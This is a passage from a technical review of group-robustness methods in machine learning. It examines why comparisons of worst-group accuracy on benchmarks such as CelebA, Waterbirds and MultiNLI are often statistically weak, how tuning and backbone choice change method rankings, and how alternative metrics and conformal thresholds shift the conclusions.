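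Four methods had high worst-group accuracy that varied little between benchmarks: CRT, reweighting, resampling and group DRO. Reweighting and resampling, when they use group labels, are the simple balancing methods described earlier. Group DRO had the best average over all the benchmarks, and resampling had the best over those that passed the three tests.

Bell and colleagues suggest that engineers with a new dataset should calculate its K, find the benchmark with the closest value and use the best method on that benchmark. They tried this on eight datasets, and it matched or beat both averages on five. One of the five was a tie, and the margins in the other four were 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.1 points. On MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, the method chosen this way scored 7.7 points below resampling. Following the advice averaged 71.8% over the eight datasets, against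 72.3% for always using resampling. Choosing a method that does consistently well is less work and, on this evidence, at least as good.

### One hundred and eighty photographs

Small differences between methods on CelebA are weak evidence that one is better. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* reports that the test set contains only 180 blond men, so each photograph changes accuracy on that group by almost 0.6 points. If a classifier recognises 89% of them, the standard error of that accuracy is √(0.89 × 0.11 / 180) = 0.023, or 2.3 points.

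Many published gaps between methods are no larger than this. In Bell and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, resampling, group DRO, the class-balanced loss and DFR scored between 85.4% and 87.8%, a difference of about four photographs. Three recent methods that use no group labels, MARLA, NSF and SAGE, scored 82.8%, 84.3% and 85.7%, a difference of about five photographs.

Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by comparing methods photograph by photograph, because every method is tested on the same 180 men. Suppose one classifier gets 158 of them right and another gets 154, with nine men classified correctly only by the first and five only by the second. The difference is 2.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1 points. That standard error is smaller than the 3.6 points for two independent samples of men, but still too large to choose between the classifiers. Papers rarely publish the individual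 predictions needed for this comparison.

Averaging over several training runs does not solve the problem either. The margin of ±0.5 points that MARLA's paper gives for CelebA measures variation between three runs, all tested on the same photographs. Testing on a different 180 blond men could move all three scores together by several points.

The comparison between methods is more reliable on MultiNLI. Its worst group has about 1,150 test pairs, so the standard error at 78% accuracy is 1.2 points, and group DRO leads simple balancing by at least 8 points. Group DRO is therefore the clearest winner on any of the benchmarks, provided that group labels are available for training, even though MultiNLI failed Bell and colleagues' third test.

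### Tuning can reverse a ranking

Whether JTT beats ERM on CelebA can depend on tuning. In SubpopBench, without group labels, JTT scored 48.3%, 9 points below ERM. Its original paper reports 81.1% with validation group labels, 34 points above the ERM baseline used earlier. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because the two experiments also used different code and searched different settings.

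A better rule for choosing a network can partly make up for missing group labels. Yang and colleagues compared several rules for deciding when to stop training, and measured how far each fell short of choosing by worst-group test accuracy. On CelebA, stopping at the highest overall validation accuracy fell short by 18.6 points. Stopping at the highest accuracy on the worst *class*, which requires no group labels, fell short by only 5.0. Averaged over six datasets, the shortfalls were 15.0 and 1.8 points.

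Worst-class accuracy suits CelebA because blond people are a small class, and a network that correctly classifies more of them usually does so for more blond men. It should be less useful on MultiNLI, where the classes are balanced and only 3% of neutral pairs contain one of the four negation words. MultiNLI is not among the six datasets, but the baselines in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* are consistent with this. ERM's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 66.4% when tuned by worst-class accuracy and 69.5% when tuned with group labels. On Waterbirds and CelebA, both ways of tuning gave the same score.

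Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, varied the tuning more systematically. They scored validation results by

Acc(α) = Σ p(g)^α · acc(g) / Σ p(g)^α,

where p(g) is the share of group g in the training data. Setting α to 1 gives average accuracy and setting it to 0 gives unbiased accuracy. Negative values favour the rare groups. In CelebA, blond men have 0.9% of the weight at α = 1, 25% at α = 0 and 91% at α = −1.

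For each method, Shrestha and colleagues trained nine networks with different learning rates and weight penalties, then used values of α from −1 to 2 to choose among them. Upweighting and group DRO were among the methods whose accuracy on blond men changed most with α. These methods can do very well on the rare group, but only if they are tuned with that group in mind. LfF was also unstable. With the setting from its original paper, it recognised 86% of blond men but did poorly on the other groups, and they could not reproduce its published results.

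### Worst-group, unbiased or something else?

Shrestha and colleagues ranked methods on CelebA by unbiased accuracy, using a ResNet-18 for each. Group DRO scored 88.5%, upweighting 87.4%, ordinary training 80.3% and LfF 77.8%. Spectral decoupling, which penalises large output scores to keep a network from relying only on its strongest features, scored 88.6% without using group labels for training. Each figure comes from a single run.

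The order was very different on their own dataset, Biased MNIST, which has seven misleading cues, such as the colour and texture of the digits. LfF came first with 56.6%, ordinary training scored 42.0%, and group DRO came last with 27.2%. Group DRO received labels for only one cue at a time in this comparison, but it still scored below ordinary training when given labels for more cues. Success on CelebA, which has only four groups, is little evidence that a method can handle thousands of groups.

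Unbiased accuracy is less noisy than worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, blond men contribute a quarter of the score, so their sampling error adds about 0.6 points instead of 2.3. This makes it easier to detect an improvement across several groups, but not one that affects only blond men, because averaging also divides that improvement by four.

Neither metric measures *precision*, the share of people labelled blond who are blond. A CelebA classifier that is right about 89% of the people in every group has a worst-group and an unbiased accuracy of 89%. But in the training set's proportions, only 14% of the men it labels blond would be blond, because it would mislabel 11% of the 66,874 men who aren't blond, and only 1,387 men are. A classifier that recognised 41% of blond men but mislabelled only 0.5% of the others would be right about 63% of the men it labelled blond.

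In experiments, Yang and colleagues found that methods with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have higher accuracy on balanced groups but lower worst-case precision on the datasets they show. The best method on a benchmark may therefore be a poor choice where false alarms are harmful, as they can be in medicine.

### The network can matter more than the method

Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, compared five methods on Waterbirds and CelebA. They froze four networks and fitted only a last layer to the features from each. The networks were a ResNet-50 trained on the task itself, CLIP, DINOv2 (which learns from images without labels) and ViT-B/16 (a transformer trained on labelled photographs).

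ERM's worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84%, depending only on the network and the dataset. The random seed had no effect because the researchers fitted the ERM classifier with a procedure that always reaches the same solution. DINOv2 produced both extremes, scoring 84% on Waterbirds and 20% on CelebA. The researchers left the 20% score out of their main analysis because it was below the 30% minimum they had set in advance.

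The best method also changed. The table gives the method with the highest worst-group accuracy in each case. Group DRO here trains only the last layer.

| Network | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DFR, 81.2% | DFR, 85.1% |
| CLIP | DFR, 83.8% | Group DRO, 90.5% |
| DINOv2 | DFR, 94.9% | Group DRO, 84.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | DFR, 87.7% | Group DRO, 87.4% |

AFR scored reasonably well on Waterbirds, between 68.6% and 89.0%, but only between 1% and 3% on CelebA with every network except ResNet-50. At its default setting, it labelled about 86% of the people blond. Octadion and colleagues tried other values of the setting that controls its weights, but even with the best value for each network, AFR scored below 48%. The published result for AFR on CelebA is 82.0%. Octadion and colleagues' simpler training set-up may partly explain the difference.

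Yang and colleagues found earlier that pretraining on larger image collections consistently improved worst-group accuracy, and that pretraining with labels usually worked better than pretraining without them. Their comparison of ResNets and transformers gave mixed results. For text, BERT did about as well as the other language models they tried. This fits less well with the higher MultiNLI scores for RoBERTa and DeBERTa described above.

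### When separate thresholds almost remove the ranking

Octadion and colleagues focused mainly on a different measure of success. In *conformal prediction*, a classifier returns a set of labels instead of one. Researchers use held-out examples to set the threshold for including a label, so that the set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, here 90%.

With CLIP features and one threshold for all groups, the prediction sets from an ordinary classifier contained the correct label for 89% of all Waterbirds images but only 51% of those in the worst group. Giving each group its own threshold raised coverage of the worst group to 85% without retraining. With a shared threshold, this coverage differed by up to 35.8 points across training methods. With separate thresholds it differed by at most 2.4 points, so the choice of training method then hardly matters by this measure.

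However, the sets become less informative. In the CLIP example, the average set for the worst group grew from 1.08 to 1.28 labels, and a set with both labels gives the user no information. Separate thresholds also require group labels for the held-out examples and, for each new image, the attribute or a prediction of it. A user who needs a single answer still needs a classifier that is accurate on the worst group.

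They also point out that the minimum of several noisy measurements tends to be too low, which also applies to worst-group accuracy. If a classifier's true accuracy is 90% on both groups of waterbirds, the lower of its two test scores will be about 0.7 points below 90% on average. Worst-group accuracy therefore slightly understates the performance of classifiers with similar accuracy on every group, compared with those that have one clearly worst group.

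### Comparisons across papers

New papers often compare their results with scores from older papers that used different networks. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) uses a ViT-B/16 for its own method but takes baseline scores from the original papers where it can. These include the scores for group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested with a ResNet-50. Shrestha and colleagues describe an earlier case, in which the paper introducing spectral decoupling compared ResNet-50 results with LfF's ResNet-18 results.

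Such differences can be larger than the gaps between methods. With a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, Octadion and colleagues measured 51.0% for ERM and 81.2% for DFR, while the published scores they cite are 72.6% and 92.9%. Comparing their DFR score with the published ERM score would reduce DFR's advantage from 30 points to less than 9.

The same benchmark name can also refer to different tests. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) studies debiasing on CelebA, Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but uses HANS to test the networks trained on MultiNLI. HANS measures reliance on word overlap, so the paper's text results do not show whether a method reduces reliance on negation words.

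Large tables may contain less independent evidence than they seem to. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* compares MARLA with 24 other methods on seven datasets, one of the broadest recent comparisons. Its scores without validation group labels for ERM, JTT and DFR on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI match those of Yang and colleagues to the decimal, including the variation between runs, so the matching results should count as one set of experiments. The comparison adds new results for EVaLS, which also retrains the last layer. Without group labels, EVaLS scored 11.6 points above ERM on Waterbirds and 25.8 points below it on MultiNLI.

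None of these comparisons includes UTKFace, so its K is unknown and its agreement with the other benchmarks is untested. No study appears to have run one method on all four datasets. A useful first study could compare ERM, group-balanced sampling, group DRO, BiasBal and DFR, with the same number of tuning attempts and the same access to group labels on every dataset. Images and text would need separate networks. The study could report both worst-group and unbiased accuracy, and publish individual predictions so that others could test whether small differences are real.
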